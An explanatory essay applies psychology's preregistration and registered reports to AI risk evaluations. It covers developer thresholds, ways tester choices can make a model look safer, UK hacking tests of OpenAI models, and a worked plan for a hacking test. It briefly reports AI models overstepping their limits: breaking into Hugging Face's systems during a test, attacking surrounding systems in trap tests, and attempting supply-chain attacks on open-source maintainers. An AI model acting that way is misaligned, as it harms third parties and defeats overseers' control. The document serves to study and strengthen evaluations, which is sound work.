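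With preregistration alone, researchers can depart from their plan more easily, as long as they disclose it. In one study that Claesen and colleagues examined, the team excluded eight people under its registered rule and then four more who had clearly ignored the instructions. The article reported both exclusions and said that keeping the four did not change the results, so readers can quickly judge the departure for themselves.

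Partly because of these drawbacks, few researchers use either practice. Pick and colleagues cite estimates that 7% to 16% of psychology articles in 2022 and 16% of political science articles in 2021 used preregistration or registered reports. An informal survey found preregistration in less than 1% of ecology and evolutionary biology studies in 2023. Preregistration has spread faster among randomized trials in economics. Brodeur and colleagues found that the preregistered share of these trials rose from under 15% in 2018 to 40% in 2021, with especially high rates at the very top journals.

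### Attempts to make it cheaper

Editors have tried to shorten the wait by scheduling reviews in advance. *Special Issue Introduction* (Bucher, Stroppe and colleagues, 2022) describes a project built around the German federal election of September 2021. The organisers also ran the national election survey, so they controlled when anyone could see the data. They published the questionnaires in June, collected short proposals in July, and set the deadline for Stage 1 manuscripts on the day before the election. They had already recruited reviewers, who took about two weeks on average, and authors revised their plans before the data came out at the end of the year.

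The process took about 12 months from proposal to finished paper. The editors encouraged 17 of the 32 proposals, received 13 full plans and accepted seven. All seven studies were completed and published. Few journals could copy this exactly, because few control the release of the data. But any journal can agree on a date with its reviewers while the authors are still writing.

In an earlier project, nine political science journals agreed in 2016 to consider plans for studies of the US election before the survey data became public. Researchers registered more than 50 plans, but only two papers from the competition were published. The organisers suspected that most entrants were early in their careers and lacked the experience to carry out their ideas. Bucher and colleagues responded by giving authors feedback at every stage, which may be one reason none of their accepted authors dropped out.

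Neither project gives a reliable rate of abandonment, because seven accepted plans are too few and many of the 50 may never have received in-principle acceptance. In the parapsychology registry, where authors have no promise of publication, more than a quarter of the confirmatory studies had no posted results, though some may still be under way. Journals could settle the matter by reporting each year how many plans they had accepted and what happened to them.

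During the COVID-19 pandemic, *Royal Society Open Science* tried to speed up review by recruiting nearly 900 scientists who were willing to review urgent study plans within a day or two of agreeing. Journals that joined the scheme aimed to finish the first round of review in seven days. This shows how much of the usual delay comes from finding reviewers and waiting for them, though scientists may be less willing to review less urgent studies that quickly.

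Results-blind review removes the wait. Authors complete the study, then submit the paper without its results, and the journal decides on that basis. This addresses publication bias by journals, but reviewers can no longer improve the design, and authors may already have p-hacked the results they are withholding. Authors may also choose this route because they found nothing. In 2015, *Comparative Political Studies* tried a version open to both plans for future studies and completed studies without their results. It received 19 submissions and accepted three. The editors noted the risk of attracting null results, and that every submission used quantitative methods.

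Funders and journals can also make their decisions together. Researchers who apply for a grant already write a detailed plan, which experts review before the study begins. Under a joint scheme, first tried in 2017, researchers also submit this plan to a journal, and successful applicants receive funding and in-principle acceptance at about the same time. This addresses both the delay and the cost of larger samples, because if reviewers ask for 400 participants, the grant can pay for them. The scheme suits expensive studies best. A psychologist who tests students in her own department may never apply for a grant, so she would still have to wait for the journal.

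## Where judgement enters AI risk evaluations

Companies that build the most capable AI models have a problem much like the psychologists'. Before releasing a model, they run AI risk evaluations, which test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a well-protected computer network. They use the results to decide what safeguards the model needs or whether to release it. The people who run these evaluations often work for the company that wants to sell the model, and they make many choices from the first question to the final decision.

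### From a threat to a decision

The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes one way to get from a test to a decision. Staff begin with a threat model, an account of how an AI model could lead to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One worry about hacking is that a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in military or industrial systems.

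Staff use the threat model to derive a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company has said it will add safeguards or hold the model back. OpenAI has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

Staff then choose tests. Automated tests come first, and each has an "indicative threshold", a preset score suggesting that the model may have reached the capability threshold. Experts can follow up with slower work, such as trying to attack real software with the model. The results depend heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, training and computing budget that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. OpenAI aims to test a version that hardly ever refuses, with the best tools available. It still treats the score as a lower bound on the model's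 ability, because outsiders may later find better elicitation methods.

The scores go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs more testing. The group considers the scores but also uses "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

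Most of the capability thresholds are verbal descriptions. A model reaches the High threshold for hacking if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", and staff have to decide which targets qualify. The clearest number is in the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. One way for a model to reach it is to produce a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep up that pace for several months.

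Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind relied mostly on descriptions rather than numbers in the frameworks they published in 2025. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. A higher threshold did include a number, requiring two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, within a single year. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* described a model that gives attackers enough help to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Testers need more concrete stand-ins for thresholds like these, and choosing them takes judgement.

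Governments have begun to require developers to publish some of this work. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. New York's RAISE Act will also require published frameworks from January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 goes further, requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice send regulators a framework and a report on each model, and in most cases must let outside evaluators test the model.

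California and the EU leave developers to define their own thresholds. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but it is much harder to check whether the company exercised "holistic judgment" correctly.

### Choices that can move a result

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists 31 ways researchers can steer an experiment on an AI model, knowingly or not. The paper covers behavioural experiments, but many of the same choices arise in risk evaluations. The table shows how some of these choices could make a model look safer than it is.

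| Choice | How it could lower the measured ability |
|---|---|
| Version of the model | Testers use a version that refuses dangerous requests, and count each refusal as a failure |
| Tasks | They pick tasks that are harder than a real attack would be |
| Prompts and tools | They give the model vague instructions or leave out software that an attacker would have |
| Computing budget | They stop the model while it is still making progress |
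| Number of attempts | They allow one attempt per task, although an attacker could make a hundred |
| Faulty runs | They look for technical faults only in runs with worrying scores |
| Scoring | They give no credit for an attack that nearly succeeds |
| Reporting | They publish only the most reassuring of several runs |

The choice of scoring method alone can greatly change the impression a result gives. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, built a simulated attack on a company network that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average. A tester could accurately report a success rate of 30%, average progress of 69%, or simply that the model can take over the network. The institute also found that performance kept rising up to its limit of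 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), so a smaller budget would have given a lower score.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports its results in several ways. OpenAI's model solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once. On a harder set that uses real software and hardware, it succeeded on 63% of the "Easy" challenges, 30% of the "Medium" ones and 39% of the "Hard" ones, and solved none of the "Elite" ones. A reader who saw only the short-challenge result would form a very different view of the model from one who saw only the Elite result. The model also did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the labels are an imperfect guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

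Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of one experiment on language models to test how far such choices can move a result. The experiment was about anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. People who are asked whether a river is longer or shorter than 5,000 miles usually guess a greater length than people who are asked about 500 miles.

She combined nine models, three background instructions, three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions, and two rules for outliers, which gave 2,430 versions. For each version she calculated an anchoring index, which is zero if the anchor has no effect and positive if it pulls estimates towards itself. In people the index is typically between 0.3 and 0.6. Her results ranged from clearly negative, meaning estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.

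A researcher could choose among defensible versions of a test and report that language models share a given human bias, lack it, or have the opposite one. She could also pick three models that agree and present them as a check on one another. Trying another version takes seconds and costs pennies, whereas a psychologist would have to recruit more people.

The simulation shows how wide the range is, but not how often an honest researcher would reach either extreme. Some of the spread also reflects real differences, since models vary and a single model may be more reliable on some questions than on others. Vaccaro presents the exercise as an illustration and then proposes a template for preregistering such experiments.

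### What readers can check

If testers reported their choices in full, readers could judge how much those choices mattered. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined public reporting on 635 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), with about 102,000 results from 5,816 models. Most of the benchmarks test general ability rather than risk.

In Reuel and colleagues' audit, the field for a link to a preregistered plan was empty for all 635 benchmarks, but this is only weak evidence that the benchmarks had no such plans. Reuel and colleagues filled in most of their records automatically from two existing collections, neither of which has a field for preregistration. The field would have been empty even if every benchmark had a public plan, unless someone had added the link separately. They also explain that they left commitments made before a test to other systems, such as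 preregistration registries. Preregistered benchmarks are probably rare, but the audit can't show how rare they are.

The median benchmark had 10.7% of its documentation filled in, equivalent to 3 of 28 fields. But only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching record in the collection that supplies much of this documentation. The low median may therefore reflect gaps in that collection as much as what the benchmarks' creators wrote.

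The findings on test settings are more useful. For 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the public record lacked at least one basic setting that another team would need to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outside group both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' records contained an average of 0% of these settings, and the outside groups' records contained an average of 16.6%. Some settings may have been published in places the audit did not cover, but a reader comparing scores would still have trouble finding them.

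These missing details can matter a lot. Only 181 groups of results allowed a comparison between organisations, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold. In one extreme case, three sources reported scores of 76.4, 70.4 and 12.0 for the same model on the same benchmark of knowledge and reasoning. A gap that large almost certainly comes from differences in how the testers ran or scored the test.

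### A model just above the threshold

Suppose a company promises to add safeguards if a model solves at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks. The model's true success rate is 52%, so it should trigger the safeguards. On average it solves 52 tasks, but luck typically moves the count by about five in either direction, and in about 31% of runs it solves fewer than 50. If the testers run the test five times and report only the lowest score, the chance that the reported score falls below the threshold is

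1 − 0.69⁵ ≈ 0.84.

A dangerous model would look safe 84% of the time, although every run was genuine.

Testers can bias a result without intending to. Suppose a model scores 54 on the first run of a test where lower scores mean less risk. Someone notices that a few tasks were badly set up and fixes them, and the second run gives 51. Someone else finds a problem with the time limit, and the third run gives 48. The team is relieved and stops looking for problems, but it might never have started looking if the first run had given 48.

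The figures of 31% and 84% assume that the model has the same 52% chance on every task. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and a model that always solves some and always fails others will score almost the same each time. If the model had a 90% chance on half of the tasks and a 14% chance on the rest, one run would fall below the threshold about 22% of the time, and the lowest of five runs would do so about 71% of the time.

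Averaging all five runs would be better than choosing one. In the simple version of the example, it lowers the chance of a falsely reassuring result from 31% to about 17%. To get that chance down to 5% with a single run, the company would need about 1,700 tasks. The company could also leave a margin and act on any score of 40 or more. A single run would then miss the model less than 1% of the time, and using the lowest of five runs would miss it about 3% of the time. The margin would also cause more false alarms, since a model with a true rate of 42%, well below the real threshold, would set off the safeguards about 69% of the time.

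Psychologists were usually tempted to find a positive result. In AI risk evaluations, the temptation is to find a reassuring one, because a worrying result can delay a release or make it more expensive. This makes careless work more dangerous than it was in psychology. A weak test is less likely to detect an effect, which works against a psychologist who wants a positive result but helps anyone who hopes an AI evaluation will find no dangerous ability.

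Weak elicitation can distort the result more than reporting only the lowest of five runs. If poor tools cut the model's success rate from 52% to 40%, a single run will fall below the threshold about 97% of the time. The testers can report every run in full and still reach the wrong conclusion.

Some testers have the opposite motive. A firm that sells protection against AI hackers may benefit from an alarming result, and a developer may want to advertise how capable its model is.

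### The UK test of December 2026

Most of these choices stop mattering when a result is far enough from any plausible threshold. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) comes close to this. The institute tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted way in and whose design had gone through a security review.

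GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the test network on all 12 attempts without human help. Its fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth attempt, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) notes that the institute had expected the test to remain unbeaten "for a lot longer".

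Twelve successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate between about 74% and 100%. It makes no practical difference whether the institute counts GPT-6 Astra's interrupted attempt as a failure or leaves it out, but the same choice could decide the outcome for a model near the threshold.

The institute also disclosed that a setup error had given the models more network access at the start than it intended. It could have discarded or repeated the runs, but it reported them with a warning. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, that access alone was not enough to break in. But these runs can't show how often the newer models would have succeeded without it.

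The network also had no security team watching for intruders, and the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Switching them off is a sensible way to measure ability, because attackers may find ways around safeguards, but it does not measure the danger from the public version, which has them on. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the result still led Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to tell organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

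### What the "Critical" rating led to

OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in hacking three months earlier. Under its framework, a model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The UK test is close to the second condition, and the institute wrote in a blog post that the results supported the Critical rating for both Astra models. Someone could still object that a network without defenders is not a hardened target.

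OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the company's reasons for the rating. The model had a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the answers had been in the training data, so staff built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Experts also used the model to attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found working attacks on both. Two systems are not obviously "many", and the model had solved no Elite challenges in Irregular's tests. OpenAI could therefore have argued for a lower rating, but it used its judgement cautiously.

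The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security standards suitable for a Critical model. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, pointed out that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical models.

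On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules and extended monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent, meaning a system that takes actions by itself.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold, but smaller ones continued. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that the company was rewriting its safety rules.

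OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August. On 1 September it formally rated Astra as Critical and said in the same announcement that the model's safeguards were good enough for release. It has since released the model.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads it. OpenAI slowed development and held back its largest run, probably a considerable sacrifice, but did not stop all work on the model. It could argue that it had specified the necessary standards by the time it gave the formal rating. The framework does not define what those standards must contain, so outsiders have little to check that claim against.

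The rating was also only one reason for the pause. OpenAI describes the two-week pause as a response to an incident earlier that summer, when another of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. It is therefore unclear how much the company would have paused because of the rating alone.

The decision to release Astra also rested on a judgement that its safeguards were sufficient. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests, which tried to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, an attacker would have about a 59% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including automated monitoring that can stop a task. Under the framework, staff are supposed to set a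 minimum effectiveness for each safeguard. The announcement gives the 91.5% refusal rate but not the minimum that Astra had to reach.

The choice of test also matters for safeguards. OpenAI set traps to see whether Astra would attack surrounding systems when it could not solve a task. It found no attempts, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol made them in 56% of tests. But Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that independent testers found the model going beyond what it was allowed to do. Both results can be true, because a model may avoid one kind of trap and still misbehave in a situation the company did not test.

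## The case for fixing AI evaluations and decision criteria in advance

OpenAI chose many of the tests for GPT-6 Astra, decided what the results meant, and judged whether the model's safeguards were good enough for release. Several groups of researchers think developers should make these choices before anyone sees the results, as scientists do in a registered report.

### Why decide early

In *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), Anthropic writes that safety evaluations help it decide whether a model is ready to deploy and which safeguards it needs. It adds that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it".

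Carro, Burnell and colleagues (2026) warn in *PREP-Eval* that developers, who want their systems to look good, can report only the tests that go well or compare a model only with weaker rivals. In recent reports from some of the largest developers, Carro and colleagues found little about why the companies had chosen their tests or whether they had run others and left them out. *PREP-Eval* compares this with medicine, where drug companies often hid evidence that a drug did not work or had side effects. Most countries now require companies to register their methods and analysis plans and get them approved before a clinical trial.

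A limit is also easier to agree on before the test. Staff who don't know how a model will score can argue about how much hacking ability is too much. Once the model has scored 52 against a limit of 50, any argument about the limit is also an argument about delaying the release.

AI testers have some advantages over psychologists here. Running another hundred tasks takes computing time, but nobody has to recruit volunteers. Software can log every run, so an outsider can check whether the company reported the first one or the best of five. And if a developer registers its plan before training the model, nobody can have seen the results yet.

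The strongest historical argument comes from companies in other industries that manipulated tests or obscured results. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. A registered plan does little to stop a company from rigging the test itself, as Volkswagen did. It is more useful against selective reporting, because outsiders know which results to ask for.

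Machine-learning researchers have tried preregistration. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, hosted workshops on it in 2020 and 2021, but Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, describe them as small initiatives with few submissions. Jessica Hullman and colleagues, in *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, split preregistration into two stages, in which researchers fix the question, data and measures before training a model, and the final method before using the test data.

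Six doctoral students tried preregistering a model evaluation using data from a survey about teenage depression. When asked what they would have done if their model had scored badly, three described steps that could have made the result unreliable, such as adjusting the model and running it on the test data again. They had just heard why preregistration matters, so filling in a preregistration form may not be enough to change researchers' habits.

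### Plans for running and reporting a test

Carro and colleagues offer a complete procedure for any AI evaluation. On their website, *PREP-Eval v1.0*, they divide the work into six phases:

| Phase | What the evaluators do |
|---|---|
| 1. Goals | State the purpose, the success criteria, and the resources and risks |
| 2. Design | Choose and justify a method, and specify the analysis |
| 3. Project plan | Write the plan, then submit it to a time-stamped repository (step 3.2) |
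| 4. Data collection | Run pilot tests, then the full test |
| 5. Analysis | Explore the data, run the planned analysis and check its assumptions |
| 6. Conclusions | Interpret the results, choose next steps, and file a final report that explains every departure from the plan (step 6.4) |

The preregistration that Carro and colleagues propose for AI evaluations is looser than a registered report. Evaluators submit their plan "for potential feedback", so nobody has to approve it. They run pilot tests after registration and may change the protocol in response if they record the changes. They may also adjust the analysis after a first look at the full data, whereas a psychologist with a registered report would have to label any new analysis at that stage exploratory. Carro and colleagues say the plan is "not carved in stone", but they want changes to be visible so that readers can judge whether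 they were innocent.

They designed the procedure for many users, including the largest developers, but think it is most useful for small and medium-sized teams. Their six examples include a customer-service chatbot and a choice between two face-recognition systems, but none tests for an ability that could cause a catastrophe.

Vaccaro, whose simulation showed how much small choices can change a result, proposes a stricter template for experiments on AI models. Researchers would record the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the settings, and limits on computing and retries. They would also name the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it, and say how they will treat refusals and garbled answers. If another model does the scoring, they would specify that model and its instructions too.

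Researchers must also disclose how many prompts they tried in pilot runs, which models they used, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. A researcher may have done nothing wrong by trying fifteen prompts before registering one, but if she kept the prompt that gave the result she expected, a fresh run with it is a weaker test than it looks. In AI research, this disclosure matters more than the registration's time stamp, since a researcher can run the whole experiment in an afternoon and register it the next morning.

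McCaslin and colleagues propose STREAM, a standard for what developers should publish after testing a model. They consulted 23 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society, and designed it initially for tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. Developers following it report the model version, the elicitation methods, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and how people or other systems perform on the same test.

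Two of the criteria concern decisions. A report should state, before its conclusions, which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability. It should also say what would have proved those conclusions wrong. The minimum for the second criterion is to state which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. For full credit, the developer must also say whether it had registered that interpretation, publicly or with a credible third party. This matters because a company that has already seen a score of 48 can easily write that 50 would have worried it.

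McCaslin and colleagues also ask developers to report any notable disagreements over the results, and how long staff had to interpret them before release. Publishing some details could help someone build a weapon, so they suggest that developers give those details to an independent body, which would contribute a statement to the report.

### Guidance from governments and auditors

In January 2026 the US standards agency NIST published a draft guide, AI 800-2, for comment. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide covers tests that computers run and score. Its three sections deal with setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The guide is voluntary and is mainly for technical staff.

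*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the NIST draft. It is by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The network tells evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, and to check whether they have enough test items. If they improve the prompts or the scoring along the way, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The guidance does not cover how to interpret results.

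RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) gives advice on every stage from design to documentation. McCaslin and colleagues note that a related checklist includes preregistering the analysis. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers experiments that randomly assign people, for example to work with or without an AI model. It recommends registering the protocol beforehand, reporting how closely the team followed it, and setting in advance how large an effect would matter in practice.

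*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends registering protocols as part of a scheme in which outsiders would assess the safety and security practices of leading AI companies. The scheme has four levels of assurance, and the paper also discusses the risks of letting companies pay their own auditors.

Researchers have also sought agreement among experts. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that a project called Evals-Consensus had published guidance after a public consultation and a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and see how the group responded. The process drew on the systematic review by Reuel and colleagues. The guidance recommends shared practices for constructing, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations. Such agreement should help with adoption, but it isn't evidence that the practices reduce bias.

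### Testing on a model that does not exist yet

A time stamp on a preregistration cannot show that a researcher hasn't already run the experiment, because anyone can use a released model at any time. To address this, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that researchers develop their method on current models, register it with a list of eligible model families, and run the confirming test on the first eligible model released afterwards.

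Thomas and colleagues, from Johns Hopkins and Carnegie Mellon, tried this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI. Presumably none were, since the reviews predate public chatbots. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer about half the time, so it would be wrong to claim that people ate less on the second day.

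The team tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. They counted a combination as a successful "hack" if it led a model to label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or to pick the second day at least 53% of the time. In the review task, 17 of 23 hacks (74%) failed on the next model, as did 32 of 44 (73%) in the diet task.

They then registered their own plan on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Six of the seven combinations that had hacked the previous model failed on the new one. Even when a simulated cheat chose the most promising combination to register, at least 60% of hacks failed. The protocol detected real effects about as often as a repeat on the same model would.

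The diet figures suggest that the hacks hardly transferred between models. Of 184 usable combinations of model and settings, 44 (24%) were hacks. If success on one model didn't predict success on the next, about 76% of hacks would fail there, and 73% did. But a false claim still had about a one-in-four chance of surviving a test on the next model, mainly because the 53% threshold is easy to reach by luck. With a threshold of 59%, which corresponds to an ordinary significance test, only two combinations were hacks, and neither worked on the next model.

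Between August 2025 and May 2026, a researcher who registered an evaluation on a random day would have waited a median of 10.3 days for the next model, much less time than Stage 1 review at a journal takes.

These experiments used AI models as measuring instruments, so they don't show how well the method works for AI risk evaluations. The method still suits AI developers, because they can register a test while their next model is in training. But fixing the prompts in advance could make the new model look weaker than it is, since prompts that get the best results from an old model may work badly on a new one. Developers should therefore register how much effort testers will put into elicitation, and let them look for the best prompts within that limit.

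### Which proposals cover the decision

Most of these proposals would set rules for how to run or report a test, and some would define what its result means, but few specify what a company must do in response.

| Proposal | The test | What the result means | The resulting action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Registered | Success criteria registered | Chosen after the results |
| Vaccaro | Registered | Rule registered | Not covered |
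| Thomas and colleagues | Registered | Rule registered | Not covered |
| McCaslin and colleagues | Reported afterwards | Stated, with full credit for saying whether it was registered | Not covered |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Aims defined first, changes recorded | Not covered | Not covered |
| *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* | Registered | Criteria registered | Deployment allowed or blocked |

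The NIST draft and the Evals-Consensus guidance also concern testing and reporting. *Frontier AI Auditing* is broader because auditors who examine a whole organisation can look at how it makes decisions as well as how it runs tests.

The last row of the table, *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026), is the exception. It proposes "gates" that an AI system must pass before deployment, with a registered protocol for checking whether the gates work. The paper argues that a company that sets the pass mark after seeing the results can make almost any gate look effective. The protocol also requires a company to address the trade-off between blocking safe systems and letting risky ones through. The paper presents a design and has no results yet.

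Company frameworks have the opposite gap. OpenAI's framework ties actions to its ratings but leaves the ratings to judgement. A company could close both gaps by registering which score leads to which action.

### Carrying over the journal format

For a risk evaluation, outside review would mean that people who don't work for the developer read the plan before the test, while there is still time to fix it. They could come from an independent evaluation group or a government body such as the AI Security Institute. Like a journal's reviewers, they would check whether there are enough tasks and whether the analysis plan is too loose. They would also ask whether the tasks resemble the threat and whether a real attacker could use more computing power than the testers plan to.

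The plan doesn't have to be public at first. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), which studies a language model tuned for questions about longevity, registered its fourth plan privately and later made it public. It also published part of the digital fingerprint of the plan's file, a code that changes if anyone alters the file. A developer could publish the full fingerprint of a bioweapons test immediately and show the test itself only to its reviewers.

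The journal's promise to publish needs more adaptation, because an AI developer can post its own reports and gains little from a guaranteed paper. Instead, the developer would have to promise that the evaluators may publish whatever they find and that any test it abandons will stay on the record.

More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations have asked for part of this. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), they call on all leading developers to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators would keep full editorial control, be open about their methods and findings, and accept no payment that depends on what they find. They were responding to similar calls from the companies themselves, so the idea has some support in the industry.

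The developer should get something in return, because otherwise it has little reason to take part. The closest equivalent to in-principle acceptance would be an agreement by its board or a regulator that a model that passes can be released without further argument about the pass mark.

A decision criterion extends what researchers already do in registered reports. Our psychologist stated what she would conclude if walking helped memory and if it did not. A developer would state what it will do in response to each possible evaluation result. The AI Security Institute similarly advises evaluators to be clear about which decision a test informs and which results would change the next step.

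The last part is checking that researchers followed their plans. This matters because Claesen and colleagues found that psychology researchers often depart from their plans without fully saying so. Software can do some of the checking for AI. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), researchers locked their plans in a system that records every edit. After each request, their program checked that the right model had answered, and stopped if it had not. If they found a flaw in a plan after running the experiment, they left the original plan in place.

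A departure from the plan also needs a consequence. *What Does a Harness Repair?* registered a rule that any recorded departure would downgrade all its claims to "descriptive only". One occurred in the fourth study, and the team applied the rule. Under an equivalent rule, a developer that departed from its plan could still publish the result but could not use it to justify a release.

### A worked plan for a hacking test

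Suppose a developer wants to know whether its next model would let unskilled criminals break into small companies' networks. While the model is still in training, the developer sends a plan to an independent evaluator. The numbers below are invented, but the calculations show what such a plan must specify.

The evaluator holds a private pool of 1,000 hacking tasks. The developer and its reviewers agree that a model able to solve 30% of them would be dangerous without stronger safeguards. They expect that, after release, outsiders with better tools could raise the model's success rate by half, so they set the test's threshold at 20% (20% × 1.5 = 30%).

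For elicitation, four engineers get two weeks and $50,000 of computing to find the best prompts and tools. They use a version of the model that does not refuse, work on 40 practice tasks from outside the pool, and log everything they try. Then they freeze the settings. In the test, the model gets ten tries at each task, with up to $50 of computing per try, and counts as solving the task if any try works.

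**Sample size.** The evaluator draws 200 tasks at random from the pool, so the main test costs at most 200 × 10 × $50 = $100,000. Because the sample is random, the usual margin of error holds even when some tasks are much harder than others.

As a quality check, the model first attempts 20 easy tasks that its predecessor always solved. If it solves fewer than 18 or refuses any, something is wrong with the setup, and the engineers must fix it before the main test can begin. These tasks serve the same purpose as a positive control in psychology.

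A model with a true success rate of exactly 20%, the threshold, would solve 40 of the 200 tasks on average, but luck would typically move the count by about six either way. The plan therefore treats a model as below the threshold only if it solves 30 tasks or fewer, a score of 15% with a margin of error of about five points. The plan would still misclassify a model exactly at the threshold about 4% of the time. That error rate would rise to about 20% if the developer could run the test five times and report the lowest score, so the plan allows only one run.

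This caution causes some false alarms. A model with a true rate of 15% would fail about 45% of the time, but one with a true rate of 10% would fail only about 1% of the time. With 50 tasks instead of 200, similar protection would require a cut-off of five, and the 10% model would fail about 38% of the time. A developer that wants fewer needless delays therefore has a reason to run a larger test.

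**Action.** The plan adds a higher threshold of 50%, with a cut-off calculated in the same way, and gives each possible score a consequence.

| Tasks solved | Conclusion | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | Below the 20% threshold | Release with ordinary safeguards |
| 31–87 | The model may have reached 20% | No release until stronger safeguards pass their own test |
| 88–200 | The model may have reached 50% | The same, plus restricted use inside the company and a report to the government |

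The safeguards need a pass mark too. If the evaluator makes 299 independent attempts to bypass them and none succeeds, it can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such attempts would work.

Suppose the model solves 34 tasks, or 17%. Without the plan, the company could truthfully announce a score below its 20% threshold. But the result is also consistent with a true rate as high as 22%, so under the plan the release has to wait.

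A staff member then reviews the 34 successes and finds that five of those tasks had the wrong software installed. Dropping them leaves 29 solved out of 195. The cut-off for 195 tasks is 29, so the model would pass. But under the plan, anyone who finds a fault must check all 200 tasks for it. The evaluator finds the same fault in six tasks that the model failed. That leaves 29 solved out of 189, where the cut-off is 28, so the release still has to wait.

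## The case that the format would not carry over to AI

Registered reports work partly by removing a motive to bend results, because in-principle acceptance commits a journal to publishing a psychologist's article whatever her study shows. An AI developer's reward is the release of its model. If release depends on a test score, the developer still has a motive to bend the results, which a fixed plan can restrain but not remove.

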